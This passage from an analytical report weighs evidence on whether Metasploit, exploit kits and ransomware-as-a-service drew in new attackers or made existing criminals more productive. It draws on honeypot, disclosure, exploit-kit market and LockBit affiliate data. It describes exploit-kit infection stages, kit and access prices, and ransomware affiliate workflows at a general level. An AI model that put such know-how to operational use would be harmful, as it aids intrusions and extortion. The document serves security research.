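| Busiest day ever was within 5 days of a later Metasploit release | about 1,300 | 1 day before release |
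| First appeared within 2 days of any release, whenever the busiest day was | 80 | just after release |

The first two filters also tested for a spike. A cluster had to be new at the time of the release or have a day near the release that was well above its average for the surrounding two months.

In all three groups, activity rose sharply around the release and faded within one or two days. Some exploits were in use a few days before Metasploit published them. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that the attackers were a small number of organised people who watched for new releases and probably had botnets ready to try them out. The researchers had expected novices to produce a bell-shaped curve, with a few early users, a peak as word spread and a decline over days or weeks.

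The filters produce part of this result. The first one keeps a cluster only if its activity peaked near the release, so the combined activity was bound to peak there too. If novices had discovered an exploit gradually and their activity had peaked three weeks after the release, the filter would have excluded them. The spike test also favours sudden rises over gradual ones.

The third filter was meant as a check, but it only partly resolves the objection. It has no rule about the busiest day, so a crowd that kept growing for weeks could have passed it. The combined activity still peaked just after the release. But every cluster in this group had to be active within two days of a release, so combining 80 of them almost automatically produces a peak then. The filter also excludes any cluster that first appeared a week after a release.

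Other parts of the result are more convincing. If the 19,000 clusters had peaked at random times over the four years, about 140 would have peaked within five days of a given release date. The first filter found 700. Some clusters may have matched exploits from several releases, giving them more chances to pass, but the difference suggests a real connection with Metasploit. The quick decline is also harder to explain away than the peak, because a new cluster that peaked early and then faded slowly would have passed the first filter.

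The study counted addresses rather than people. In the second group, the peak one day before release came almost entirely from one exploit. On that day nearly 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, contacted just two of the roughly 50 sites, one in France and one in Luxembourg. That looks much more like one person with a botnet than 230 novices acting independently. If so, the number of attackers may have been even smaller than the modest address totals.

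Honeypots also record only attackers who scan large parts of the Internet. A teenager who used Metasploit against a school's server would not have appeared in the data. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that new exploits did not lead many more people to start mass scanning, but it offers almost no evidence about novices who chose specific targets.

### Does open disclosure increase the number of attacks?

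If publishing details of a flaw brought in many new attackers, it should raise the total number of attacks on that flaw. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) tested something close to this in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws first reported privately to the software maker or a security company (limited disclosure). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, from 2006 and 2007.

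After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In their summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that full disclosure also makes defenders act sooner, so attackers give up on the flaw earlier and move on to others.

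We would expect this pattern if full disclosure changes the timing of a burst but not its size. It fits a limited group of attackers who switch to whatever flaw is easiest to exploit at the moment. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when many new flaws came out, perhaps because attackers deliberately chose times when security staff were busy, which novices just trying out a new tool would be unlikely to do.

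The result is a limited test of Metasploit's effect. Full disclosure makes a flaw public but does not always include working code, and novices cannot write an exploit from a description. Firms that pay for intrusion detection also probably patch faster than most, which would shorten attacks. The total might have risen among households and small businesses.

### Fifteen times as much activity

A later study of exploit code itself, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), seems to contradict this. Kenna, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. The table below shows how many had public exploit code and how many had recorded attacks.

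| | Attacks recorded | No attacks recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 1.3% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| No public exploit code | 2.4% | 91.1% | 93.5% |

Recorded attacks exploited 20% of the flaws that had public exploit code and 2.6% of those that did not, a ratio of about eight to one. An earlier volume in the series had found a ratio of seven to one, according to Cyentia. But about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public exploit code.

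Among flaws that were exploited, Kenna found that those with published exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations. Activity per affected organisation was about 2.5 times as high, so most of the difference came from attacks reaching more organisations. Among exploited flaws that let an attacker run programs on a computer remotely, those with published code had nearly 30 times as much total activity.

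When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch was first. The previous volume put the gap at 47 days. Kenna warns against relying on either number because the gap grows with the length of time studied.

One explanation for the difference is that public code lets many more people attack. At least three others probably each account for part of it.

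Serious flaws in widely used programs attract both the people who write exploits for Metasploit and criminals, who would have attacked them anyway. Kenna's comparison of remotely exploitable flaws partly addresses this problem because it compares serious flaws with each other, and the gap there is even wider. But it does not adjust for how many people use the software.

Sometimes people publish exploit code because attacks are already happening. In August 2012, criminals were already exploiting a flaw in Java when Metasploit added an exploit for it, and Oracle had not yet released a patch. In a comparison like Kenna's, such a case counts as early code followed by early attacks, although the attacks came first. If Moore was right that most browser exploits in Metasploit came from real attacks, such cases could explain a good part of the 98 days.

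**Public code makes attacks easier to detect.** Security products recognise many attacks by their signatures, which are easier to write when the exploit is available. Attacks on flaws without public code may therefore go unnoticed. Kenna tested a version of this idea. It reasoned that if attacks had been going on unseen, detections should spike as soon as a signature came out, but less than 0.2% of all detections came on the first day.

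The lack of a spike on the first day does not show that attacks had been rare beforehand, because steady attacks over two years would put only about 0.14% of detections on any one day. Kenna also found that signatures took longer to appear when code came out before the patch, which is better evidence that detection does not explain the 98 days. That finding does not show how much detection explains the 15-fold difference between flaws with public code and flaws without it.

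**Attackers may switch between flaws.** Suppose attackers make 240 attempts a month against ten similar flaws, 24 against each. Someone then publishes an exploit for one of them, and attackers shift their efforts until that flaw gets 150 attempts and the other nine get 10 each. The flaw with the published exploit now gets 15 times as many attempts as any other, but the total is still 240 and nobody new has started attacking.

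In this invented example, Kenna's 15-fold difference appears even though the total does not change. Mitra and Ransbotham's result differs slightly, because they found no change in the total for each flaw, not only across all flaws. Still, the example shows that comparing flaws cannot reveal how many attackers there are.

The two studies disagree about defenders. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures. Kenna measured how long nearly 500 organisations took to fix flaws, and the average was 63 days when exploit code came out before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. Part of the delay is unsurprising, since organisations can't install a patch before it is released. Still, publishing code early did not bring the quick fixes Moore hoped for, at least from 2017 to 2020, when software makers were already much more responsive than in 2003.

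Kenna found that attack activity built up gradually over the two years it followed, and called the process "more of a slow burn than an explosion". The bursts that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier saw in the honeypot data may therefore have been only the first and most visible use of each exploit. One would expect slow growth if the code were spreading through a large population of less skilled users, but also if criminals were gradually adding the exploit to their botnets and exploit kits.

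### Attacks before and after disclosure

Following the same flaw over time avoids some of these problems, because its appeal to attackers stays roughly the same. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) did such a study at the antivirus company Symantec, published as *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before its public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras started from malicious files that Symantec had learned to recognise, then searched records from 11 million computers to see when each file had first appeared. This let them find attacks that nobody had detected at the time.

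They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Attackers had used 15 of the 18 against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold.

This is the best evidence that a lack of information had been holding attackers back. The first people to exploit these flaws had kept them secret, and many others began exploiting them once they became public. Bilge and Dumitras think this happened mainly because criminals copied proven exploits into other malware.

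But the increase is weaker evidence of new attackers than it sounds. The 100,000-fold figure is the maximum, not the average, and it starts from almost nothing. It also counts malicious files, and one criminal can repackage the same exploit in thousands of slightly different files to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. But by their account, the people who copied the exploits were already producing malware, so most were existing attackers with a new way to break in.

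### Faster exploitation in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that, among exploited flaws with public exploit code, attackers had struck 91% within 48 hours of the code's publication, and the fastest within 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). CrowdStrike argues that public research also lowers the cost and skill needed to develop an exploit (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*).

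The 91% refers only to flaws that attackers did exploit. Lagonsin's article applies it to all vulnerabilities with public code, which would be a far stronger claim. Condon (2026) reports in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* that the company VulnCheck counted public exploits for more than 10,000 of the vulnerabilities numbered in 2025. Only about 420 of that year's vulnerabilities had known attacks by the end of the year. Even if all 420 had public code, attackers were known to have exploited no more than about 4% of the flaws with public code.

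Other companies' figures also show fast exploitation, but they cover different sets of flaws. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that 63% of 332 exploited flaws were exploited within a week and 85% within 30 days. Bilge and Dumitras found 42% within 30 days for 2008 to 2011. The sources are too different for an exact comparison, but a change that large is probably real.

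Much of the acceleration did not come from published code. Google's estimate of the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means that attackers typically start before the patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links the trend to growing use of zero-days, including by espionage groups that specialise in network equipment and are among the most skilled attackers. Condon found that a third of the flaws ransomware groups were known to have used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

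Some attackers seem to be active even before a flaw is disclosed. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* (2026) describes 104 surges of traffic aimed at network equipment from particular vendors. In 68 cases, the vendor disclosed a new flaw a median of 11 days later.

Public exploit code remains one of the best predictors of which flaws attackers will exploit. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) lists links to Metasploit and to Exploit DB, a public archive of exploits, among the data most closely correlated with exploitation. Cyentia found that flaws with a Metasploit exploit were far more likely to be attacked than flaws with one in Exploit DB. This may be because reliable, easy-to-use code leads to more attacks than other public code, or because Metasploit's contributors are good at picking the flaws that attackers want.

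The leading prediction model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also uses public code as a warning sign. A new version in June 2026 improved on the previous one by 23%, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, and one of the changes was better recognition of published exploits. But public code can help predict attacks whether it causes them or merely appears alongside them.

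The first half of 2026 offers a rough test of whether a shortage of flaws and exploits had been limiting attackers. Newly published vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months (Garrity 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Exploits were also appearing faster. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025 (Peterson 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*).

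Attackers did not keep pace, as the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Only about 200 came under attack within 31 days of publication, in line with Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication showed no clear trend, at 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025 and 23.4% in early 2026. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

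These figures probably overstate how much useful code attackers gained. Peterson found many fake exploits written by AI, and the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit. Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often takes months to emerge, so the count for 2026 will rise. Because VulnCheck counts exploited flaws, not attacks, a growing number of attackers could still be exploiting the same 200 flaws.

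## How did exploit kits let people without exploit skills infect computers?

Exploit kits, which criminals could buy from 2006, automated much of what Metasploit left to its users. When someone opened a particular web page, the kit looked for flaws in their computer and ran the exploits. The customer needed no knowledge of exploits, but still had to bring visitors to the page and make money from the infected computers.

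### From a web page to an infected computer

*Evolution of Exploit Kits* (Chen and Li, 2015), a paper for the security company Trend Micro, divides the process into four stages: contact, redirect, exploit and infect. Victims often start on a legitimate website that an attacker has broken into, or that displays a malicious advertisement. Others click on a link in a spam e-mail. Their browser then passes through one or more intermediate pages, which hide the final destination and can filter visitors, for example by turning away everyone outside a chosen country.

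The browser ends up at a server that runs the kit. The kit checks the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-on programs such as Java and Flash) and picks an exploit to match. If the visitor has not patched the flaw it targets, the exploit makes the computer download and run whatever malware the customer has chosen, without the visitor agreeing to install anything.

Many kits tried old exploits before new ones. Marc Fossi, editor of a Symantec report on attack kits, said this helped keep the newer exploits from being noticed (Prince, 2011, *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground*). The kits also counted how often each exploit succeeded. Fossi compared the kits to web design software, which lets people build elaborate sites without writing the code by hand.

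### What the customer still had to do

How much of the work the kit did depended on what the customer bought. The table is based on the business models that *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes.

| Job | Customer buys the software | Customer rents a server | Customer buys infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying exploits | Kit author | Kit author | Kit author |
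| Running the server | Customer | Kit author | Infection service |
| Bringing in victims | Customer | Customer | Infection service |
| Choosing the malware | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Making money | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The infection services in the last column bought visitors from website owners. One, SellMeYourTraffic, paid $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits, accepted visitors of any quality, and sent them to servers running the Blackhole kit. Another, Traffbiz, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia and showed visitors from other countries an ordinary banner.

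These prices give a rough idea of what an infection cost. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel, which Grier and colleagues cite as anecdotal evidence, show it infecting 9% to 14% of visitors. At that rate, a customer who rented Blackhole for a month at $500 and bought 100,000 visits at $3 per thousand would have spent $800 to infect 9,000 to 14,000 computers, or about 6 to 9 cents each. The true cost was probably higher, since $3 is what a service paid for visitors, not what it charged, and cheap traffic may have had a lower infection rate.

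Customers still had to find a way to make money from the infected computers. They could install programs that stole bank passwords, sent spam or showed false virus warnings and charged to remove the "virus". They could also install a dropper, a program that lets other criminals pay to put their own malware on the computer. In principle, a novice could pay for every stage of the attack except the last and then sell the results.

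Selling infected computers may not have been very profitable. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2011) mentions an underground advertisement offering 10,000 hijacked computers for $15, or 0.15 cents each. Someone who paid 6 cents per infection and sold at that price would have lost nearly all their money. A single advertisement is weak evidence of the going rate, and the offer may have been a fraud or the computers nearly worthless. But if infected computers were anywhere near that cheap, most of the money went to people who knew how to use them.

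### From a $15 program to a rented server

The first kit on the Russian underground market, WebAttacker, appeared in 2006. It cost $15 according to Symantec and $20 according to Chen and Li, and came with technical support and exploits for seven known flaws. MPack, by three Russian programmers, followed in December 2006 at $1,000. It gave customers more detailed statistics on their victims, such as their locations.

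MPack was a script, so buyers could copy it, change it a little and resell it as their own. Fossi told Dark Reading's *Crimeware Toolkits Driving Most Online Malware* (2011) that this led to a lot of piracy. Pirated copies presumably helped the kits reach people who would not have paid $1,000, and MPack's price later fell considerably. Sellers responded with technical limits on copying. For example, the Phoenix kit's licence covered a single domain (a web address such as example.com) and cost $400 in November 2009. By the time of Grier and colleagues' study, current versions started at $2,200.

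Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, introduced rented servers with the kit already installed. Customers chose the malware and sent visitors to the server, while Blackhole's author registered the domains, updated the exploits and provided support. Renting cost up to $500 a month. Customers who wanted to run the kit themselves could buy a licence for $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year, according to Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime.

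Grier and colleagues give the lowest rental price as $50 for an hour and remark that this is oddly close to the price for a month. Threatpost, a security news site, gives it as $50 for a day, which makes more sense. At that price, someone could try a kit for less than many video games cost.

The best kits were far more expensive. Blackhole's author also sold one called Cool for $10,000 a month, and researchers believed that only two gangs used it. In 2016 the Neutrino kit cost $7,000 a month, after its seller doubled the price as a rival kit declined. Novices could therefore get kits, but often not the ones with the newest exploits.

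### Who used the kits in 2012?

Grier and colleagues did the most detailed study of how criminals used exploit kits. They started with 77,353 malicious URLs (web page addresses) from Google's Safe Browsing service, which opens suspicious pages in a browser and checks for signs of an attack. These URLs led to 4,967 different malware files. They collected another 5,341 by repeatedly visiting servers known to run Blackhole or Phoenix, for a total of 10,308.

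They then ran the malware on isolated Windows machines. Software grouped files that behaved alike, such as by contacting the same domains or displaying the same window, and analysts worked out which malware family each group belonged to. The researchers identified the kits mainly by the format of their URLs. Customers of the same kit used different domains, but the rest of the address followed the same pattern.

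Blackhole was behind 29% of the malicious URLs, and a kit called Incognito came second. The attacks installed at least 32 families of malware. The paper's summary attributes 92% of the URLs to nine kits, but this seems to be a mistake, because the 92% apparently includes links that led straight to a malware file. The researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved in those. In their breakdown by domain, kits account for 47% of the sites where victims started and these direct links for 49%.

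The number of malware families a kit installed is a poor measure of how many customers it had, because many criminals can use the same malware and one criminal can use several kinds. Still, the differences between kits probably reflect who was using them. Blackhole installed the widest range of malware, which suggests it had many independent customers. But 92% of the domains that led to Incognito, the second most common kit, installed SpyEye, a program that steals bank passwords. Grier and colleagues found this surprising for a product that anyone could buy. Incognito may have had only a few active customers, or even one.

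Four malware families also accounted for 63% of visits to pages with exploits, and one of them, ZeroAccess, for 35%. Grier and colleagues estimated these shares from records of DNS lookups, the requests that computers make to find a website's numerical address. Three quarters of the lookups came from a single American Internet provider, so the ranking may have been different elsewhere. The figures also measure visits rather than infections.

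The domains that hosted the exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, while the hacked websites that sent them visitors had been in use for a median of 44 days. Anyone running a kit therefore had to keep finding new domains, perhaps several times a day, but customers who rented a server didn't have to do this themselves. The rapid turnover also makes the number of malicious domains a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one customer who changed domains every 2.5 hours would use nearly 300 in a month.

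### Was the market open to anyone?

Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* says such services let anyone become a cybercriminal "with minimal investment". *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) gives a more complicated picture. Allodi joined a Russian forum where sellers offered Blackhole and other leading kits, and studied its trade from 2010 to 2017. The study calls the forum RuMarket to protect the researcher's cover.

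Getting into the forum took about six months. Administrators wanted evidence that applicants had been active on related hacking forums, and Allodi also needed some Russian. These requirements would have put off a curious outsider, but not someone who already spent a lot of time on Russian hacking forums. The administrators began to enforce them only after Russian police arrested a prominent member in 2013, and had relaxed them by 2017. The forum was therefore probably easier to join during Blackhole's best years.

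Many underground markets are full of fraud, and a buyer who cannot judge an exploit is easy to cheat. Novices who got into RuMarket had some protection because its administrators punished cheats and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods.

Allodi found 22 exploit sellers offering 38 products. Only six were exploit kits, while 26 were standalone exploits, which buyers had to adapt and deliver themselves, and six were malware packages with exploits built in. The sample covers only products whose sellers gave the standard reference numbers of the flaws their exploits used, so the true numbers were higher.

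Kits were the cheapest way to get exploits. Half of them cost $400 or less to rent for about three weeks and contained seven exploits on average, while the median standalone product cost $3,000 and usually contained one. The price of kits fell by about a quarter a year, although this trend is based on a handful of products. Forum members also replied more to posts about kits, and they discussed the typical kit for more than 500 days, compared with about 220 for the other products. Allodi suggests that kits drew more discussion partly because they were easier to use, and that their low prices may have attracted would-be criminals. But the forum data do not show how skilled the buyers were.

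Allodi also tested whether trade on the forum was related to real attacks. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, Symantec had recorded attacks using 66. For flaws of equal severity, exploits whose advertisements drew twice as many replies had roughly twice the odds of recorded attacks, and exploits at twice the price had about half the odds.

We would expect this if cheap, popular products let more people attack. However, as Allodi acknowledges, the study cannot show that trade caused the attacks. As in Kenna's comparison, the most useful flaws may have attracted everyone, including attackers who had never visited the forum. Also, only 12 exploits had no recorded attacks, so a few different cases could have changed the result noticeably.

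Dark Reading said the kits were not "exactly point-and-click". Fossi described the newcomers specifically as criminals moving into computer crime, whereas in the past people who were good with computers had turned to crime. This fits the jobs that the kits left to the customer, but Fossi gave no figures for how many criminals had made the move.

### Kits grew in stages

Chen and Li list the kits that Trend Micro knew of in each year. The number of active kits includes the new ones.

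| Year | New kits | Active kits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 2 |
| 2007 | 5 | 6 |
| 2008 | 3 | 7 |
| 2009 | 12 | 14 |
| 2010 | 6 | 11 |
| 2011 | 5 | 13 |
| 2012 | 20 | 26 |
| 2013 | 14 | 28 |

The number of active kits doubled in 2009 and again in 2012, with little change in between. It peaked in 2013, the year Russian police arrested Blackhole's author. Neither jump coincided with the release of the first kits or of Blackhole. The 2012 increase fits Chen and Li's explanation that successful kits encouraged others to develop their own. (Chen and Li also write that 70 kits were active in early 2015, but 70 is the number released since 2006, most of which had disappeared.)

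More kits don't necessarily mean more attackers, because existing customers may just have had more choice. The list also doesn't reliably show which kits people were using. It shows MPack as active only in 2006 and 2007, but Symantec found that MPack was the most common kit on malicious websites between July 2009 and June 2010, with a 48% share. Old copies evidently stayed in use long after the kit left the market.

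The number of sellers on RuMarket grew more smoothly, by about three a year throughout Allodi's study. Allodi takes this as a sign of a growing market, but the growth was slow, with no visible jump.

### Did infections jump?

The only long-running figures on attacks come from companies that sold protection against them, mainly Symantec. These figures count malware files or blocked attacks, not infected computers, and they can rise because more people install the company's software.

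The closest thing to a jump came in 2007. Symantec counted about 212,000 new malware samples in the first half of that year, almost three times as many as in the previous six months, according to The Register (2007). Symantec's Oliver Friedrichs said this growth would have been impossible without MPack and similar kits, and the timing fits, since the first complete version of MPack had come out in December 2006. But the number of samples had already risen by at least a third in the second half of 2006, and a count of samples, like the count of virus variants in the 1990s, is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

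It is unclear how many hacked websites sent visitors to MPack. Chen and Li report more than 3,000, while The Register cites estimates of as many as 500,000.

Symantec's figures for 2010 are more useful because they include monthly data. There were 93% more web-based attacks per day than in 2009, but Symantec wrote that this was "not a sudden change". Although the monthly numbers fluctuated a good deal, attacks had risen steadily since the company began tracking them at the start of 2009. In interrupted time series terms, the data show a slope and no clear step. But they begin three years after the first kits, so they cannot show whether there was a step in 2006 or 2007.

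Symantec attributed two thirds of web-based attack activity in 2010 to kits and concluded that they were probably responsible for much of that year's increase in attacks. An earlier Symantec report gives 61% for the year to June 2010. If the share in 2009 was also about 61%, attacks with kits slightly more than doubled in 2010, but other web attacks also rose by about 65%, so something besides kits must have contributed to the growth, such as more people online or more computers with Symantec's software. This calculation is rough because the two periods overlap and Symantec may not have measured the share in the same way. Its category of attack kits also included tools other than exploit kits, such as ZeuS, a kit for making malware that steals bank passwords.

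Growth continued in 2011, when Symantec blocked 5.5 billion attacks of all kinds, 81% more than the year before, according to iTnews' *Off-the-shelf kits trigger record number of attacks*. The article says kits fueled the increase, but this figure is also a count of attacks, not attackers.

### How many customers were there?

The only figure for customer numbers comes from Group-IB, a Russian security company that helped the police investigate Blackhole. It said Blackhole's author had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

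The two numbers work out to at most $50 per customer per month, much less than Blackhole's usual prices. A one-year licence cost the equivalent of $125 a month, and renting a server by the month cost $500. At those prices, $50,000 a month would come from 100 to 400 customers at a time, so the 1,000 probably includes former customers or people who rented the kit for a day or two. If the income also included $10,000 a month from each of two gangs for Cool, Blackhole had even fewer regular customers.

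Blackhole accounted for nearly 60% of the starting domains that Grier and colleagues traced to a kit. If the other kits had as many customers per starting domain as Blackhole, all the kits together had somewhat under 2,000 customers. This estimate is very loose. It leaves out anyone using a pirated copy, and some customers were gangs with several members. But it suggests that the kits had thousands of paying customers at most, even though Symantec was blocking billions of attacks a year.

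Nobody has published a similar figure for 2006 or for the years just before Blackhole, so we cannot tell how quickly the number of customers grew. Group-IB's figure also counts novices together with criminals who were already infecting computers by other means and switched to Blackhole because it was cheaper than developing their own exploits.

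## Did ransomware-as-a-service bring in more criminals or make existing ones more productive?

Exploit kits put malware on computers but left customers to make money from it. Ransomware-as-a-service supplies a way to make money, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The developers leave the attack to affiliates, separate people or groups who run the software and do the hardest work, which is breaking into a company's network and taking control of its computers.

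### How criminals divide the work and the money

LockBit, which began in 2019 and was the most active service until early 2024, is the best-documented example. Its developers ran a control panel where affiliates built their attacks. They also ran a leak site, a dark-web page for naming victims and threatening to publish their stolen data unless they paid. LockBit's rules gave the developers 20% of each ransom, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing 'unprecedented' intelligence*.

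Affiliates who don't want to break into a company's network themselves can buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who sells log-ins or other ways in. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) estimates from cryptocurrency records that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, compared with about $820 million in ransoms. It also cites the company Darkweb IQ, which found that the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access of limited use, and says that full control of a company's network still sells for much more. A surge in buyers would by itself have raised the price, so the supply of access has probably grown faster than the number of criminals able to use it.

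In May 2026, records leaked from The Gentlemen, a ransomware service that had appeared the year before. *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that in one negotiation in those records, the group first demanded $250,000 and received $190,000. Under the split The Gentlemen advertised, affiliates would have kept 90% ($171,000) and the operator 10% ($19,000). Affiliates often worked together and shared the proceeds, so a team of three splitting the money equally would have received $57,000 each. Under LockBit's terms, the developers would have taken 20%, or $38,000.

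### From open sign-up to selection

The first services nearly fit the threshold argument. Tox, which appeared in May 2015, let anyone create ransomware for free by choosing a ransom and filling in a short form. Its developer kept 20% of the proceeds. Users still had to get the file onto victims' computers themselves. The developer put the service up for sale within weeks, after it attracted publicity.

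Cerber, from 2016, was much larger, and its affiliates spread it mainly through spam and exploit kits. Check Point counted 161 active campaigns in July 2016, which infected about 150,000 computers and brought in about $195,000. Cerber's developer took 40%, leaving affiliates an average of roughly $730 per campaign. An open service could evidently attract many users, but most of them can't have earned much.

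Later services targeted companies, which could pay far more than individuals, and became more selective about whom they recruited. REvil, which started in 2019, interviewed applicants and in 2020 deposited $1 million in Bitcoin on a Russian-language forum to impress skilled recruits. Conti paid many of its people salaries. LockBit charged affiliates thousands of dollars to join.

Ransomware operators had reason to turn away unskilled customers. Their software needed no skill to use, but encrypting the files had become the easy part of an attack. In The Gentlemen's leaked chats, members discuss how to find a way in, gain administrator rights, disable security software and copy the victim's data before they encrypt anything. The group therefore advertised for penetration testers. An applicant without those skills would bring in no money and could still harm the group, for example by working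 undercover for the police or by letting antivirus companies obtain the software.

An incompetent affiliate can also damage the service's reputation. Victims pay only if they expect to get their files back, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) notes that large services invest in working decryption tools for this reason. By contrast, a small group called Obscura had a bug in its software that made large files unrecoverable even if the victim paid.

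Ransomware services also compete for skilled affiliates through the terms they offer. The Gentlemen gives affiliates 90% of ransom payments, against an industry standard of 80%, and Check Point credits that share with attracting experienced people from rival services. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* lists a scarcity of talent among the problems of leading groups around 2023. The services would have had little reason to compete for skilled people if they had made skill unnecessary.

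LockBit's standards for affiliates were looser than it claimed. In December 2022, after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the affiliate. Britain's National Crime Agency (2024), in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, found that the affiliate had stayed and gone on to build 127 attacks, negotiate with 50 victims and collect several ransoms. By September 2025, after a police operation had damaged its reputation, LockBit was asking new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500.

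### How many LockBit recruits became working attackers?

The National Crime Agency took over LockBit's systems in February 2024 and obtained its records, which provide a much better count of attackers than any figure for exploit kits.

| | Affiliates | Share of all identified |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
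| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Three quarters of the recruits got as far as building an attack. At the booters Karami and colleagues studied, only about 14% of registered users had even paid for a subscription, which is unsurprising because a curious teenager can open a booter account for free.

Up to 114 affiliates apparently never made any money. Some may have been novices who found that the software was not enough. Others may have been competent criminals who joined shortly before the police intervened, or who chose victims with good backups. They could still do serious harm, because 39 of the unpaid affiliates had begun negotiating with victims.

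The affiliates who did attack were busy. Between June 2022 and February 2024, 148 affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks, an average of about 47 each. Building an attack means preparing the software, which some affiliates may never have used. At least 2,110 victims entered negotiations, or about 18 for each affiliate who negotiated. TRM Labs estimates in *UK's NCA, U.S. DOJ, FBI and Europol Disrupt Lockbit Ransomware Group* that LockBit's administrators and affiliates had received over $200 million since 2022. If affiliates kept 80% of that, the 80 who were paid made an average of about $2 million each, though a few probably took most of it.

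Officials believed that LockBit accounted for 25% of all ransomware attacks. If other attackers were about as productive, LockBit's 148 working affiliates would imply roughly 600 worldwide over about two years. The number of people could be higher, because TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* describes the affiliates as groups and individuals. It could also be lower, because some affiliates worked for more than one service. Either way, a few hundred affiliates, most of them not much more than a handful of people, were enough to produce one of the costliest kinds of cybercrime.

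Their earlier careers are harder to establish. Computer Weekly's *Unmasked* reports that one LockBit affiliate was a prominent member of Evil Corp, an established Russian cybercrime group. The founder of The Gentlemen had been an affiliate of Embargo, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin, and left Qilin after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. But investigators tend to name the most successful criminals, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical recruit.

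### Conti's employees and The Gentlemen's veterans

Conti recruited people from outside cybercrime. In February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. They show an organisation of between 60 and a little over 100 people, including managers, programmers, testers, recruiters and negotiators. Many earned about $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Conti found some of them through ordinary job sites, and a few may not have known at first who they were working for.

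Conti also trained people to break in. In August 2021 an affiliate angry at receiving only $1,500 published the group's manuals, which explained the work step by step. A novice could therefore learn the trade at Conti, though more from instruction and supervision than from the software. Conti also had to find, pay and manage each recruit, which limited how fast it could grow. In *Money over Morals* (2022), an analysis of the chats, Gray, Cable and colleagues traced more than $80 million in likely ransoms to Conti and its predecessor, so the group could easily afford a payroll of that size.

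The Gentlemen had far fewer people. The leaked chats show nine accounts in regular contact, and the group's leak site had listed 412 victims by May 2026. Check Point Research linked 29 attacks to eight affiliates, one of whom carried out ten. The administrator carried out four. The group almost certainly had other affiliates, and one message mentions "rookies" on an internal system. But even if there were 27 attackers, three times the number in the chats, each would have averaged about 15 listed victims in roughly eight months.

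The Gentlemen named 38 victims within weeks of launching. The group started fast because its founder was experienced and it already had access to about 14,700 compromised network security devices. On a chart of ransomware groups, it appears as a new entrant in 2025, although its leader had been in the business for years.

On this evidence, the services mainly raised the output of people who could already break into networks. Intruders no longer needed to write ransomware, run a leak site or build a payment system, so they could spend that time attacking more victims. The services also recruited newcomers, but only dozens or hundreds, and many of them earned nothing.

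### Victims, groups and payments since 2019

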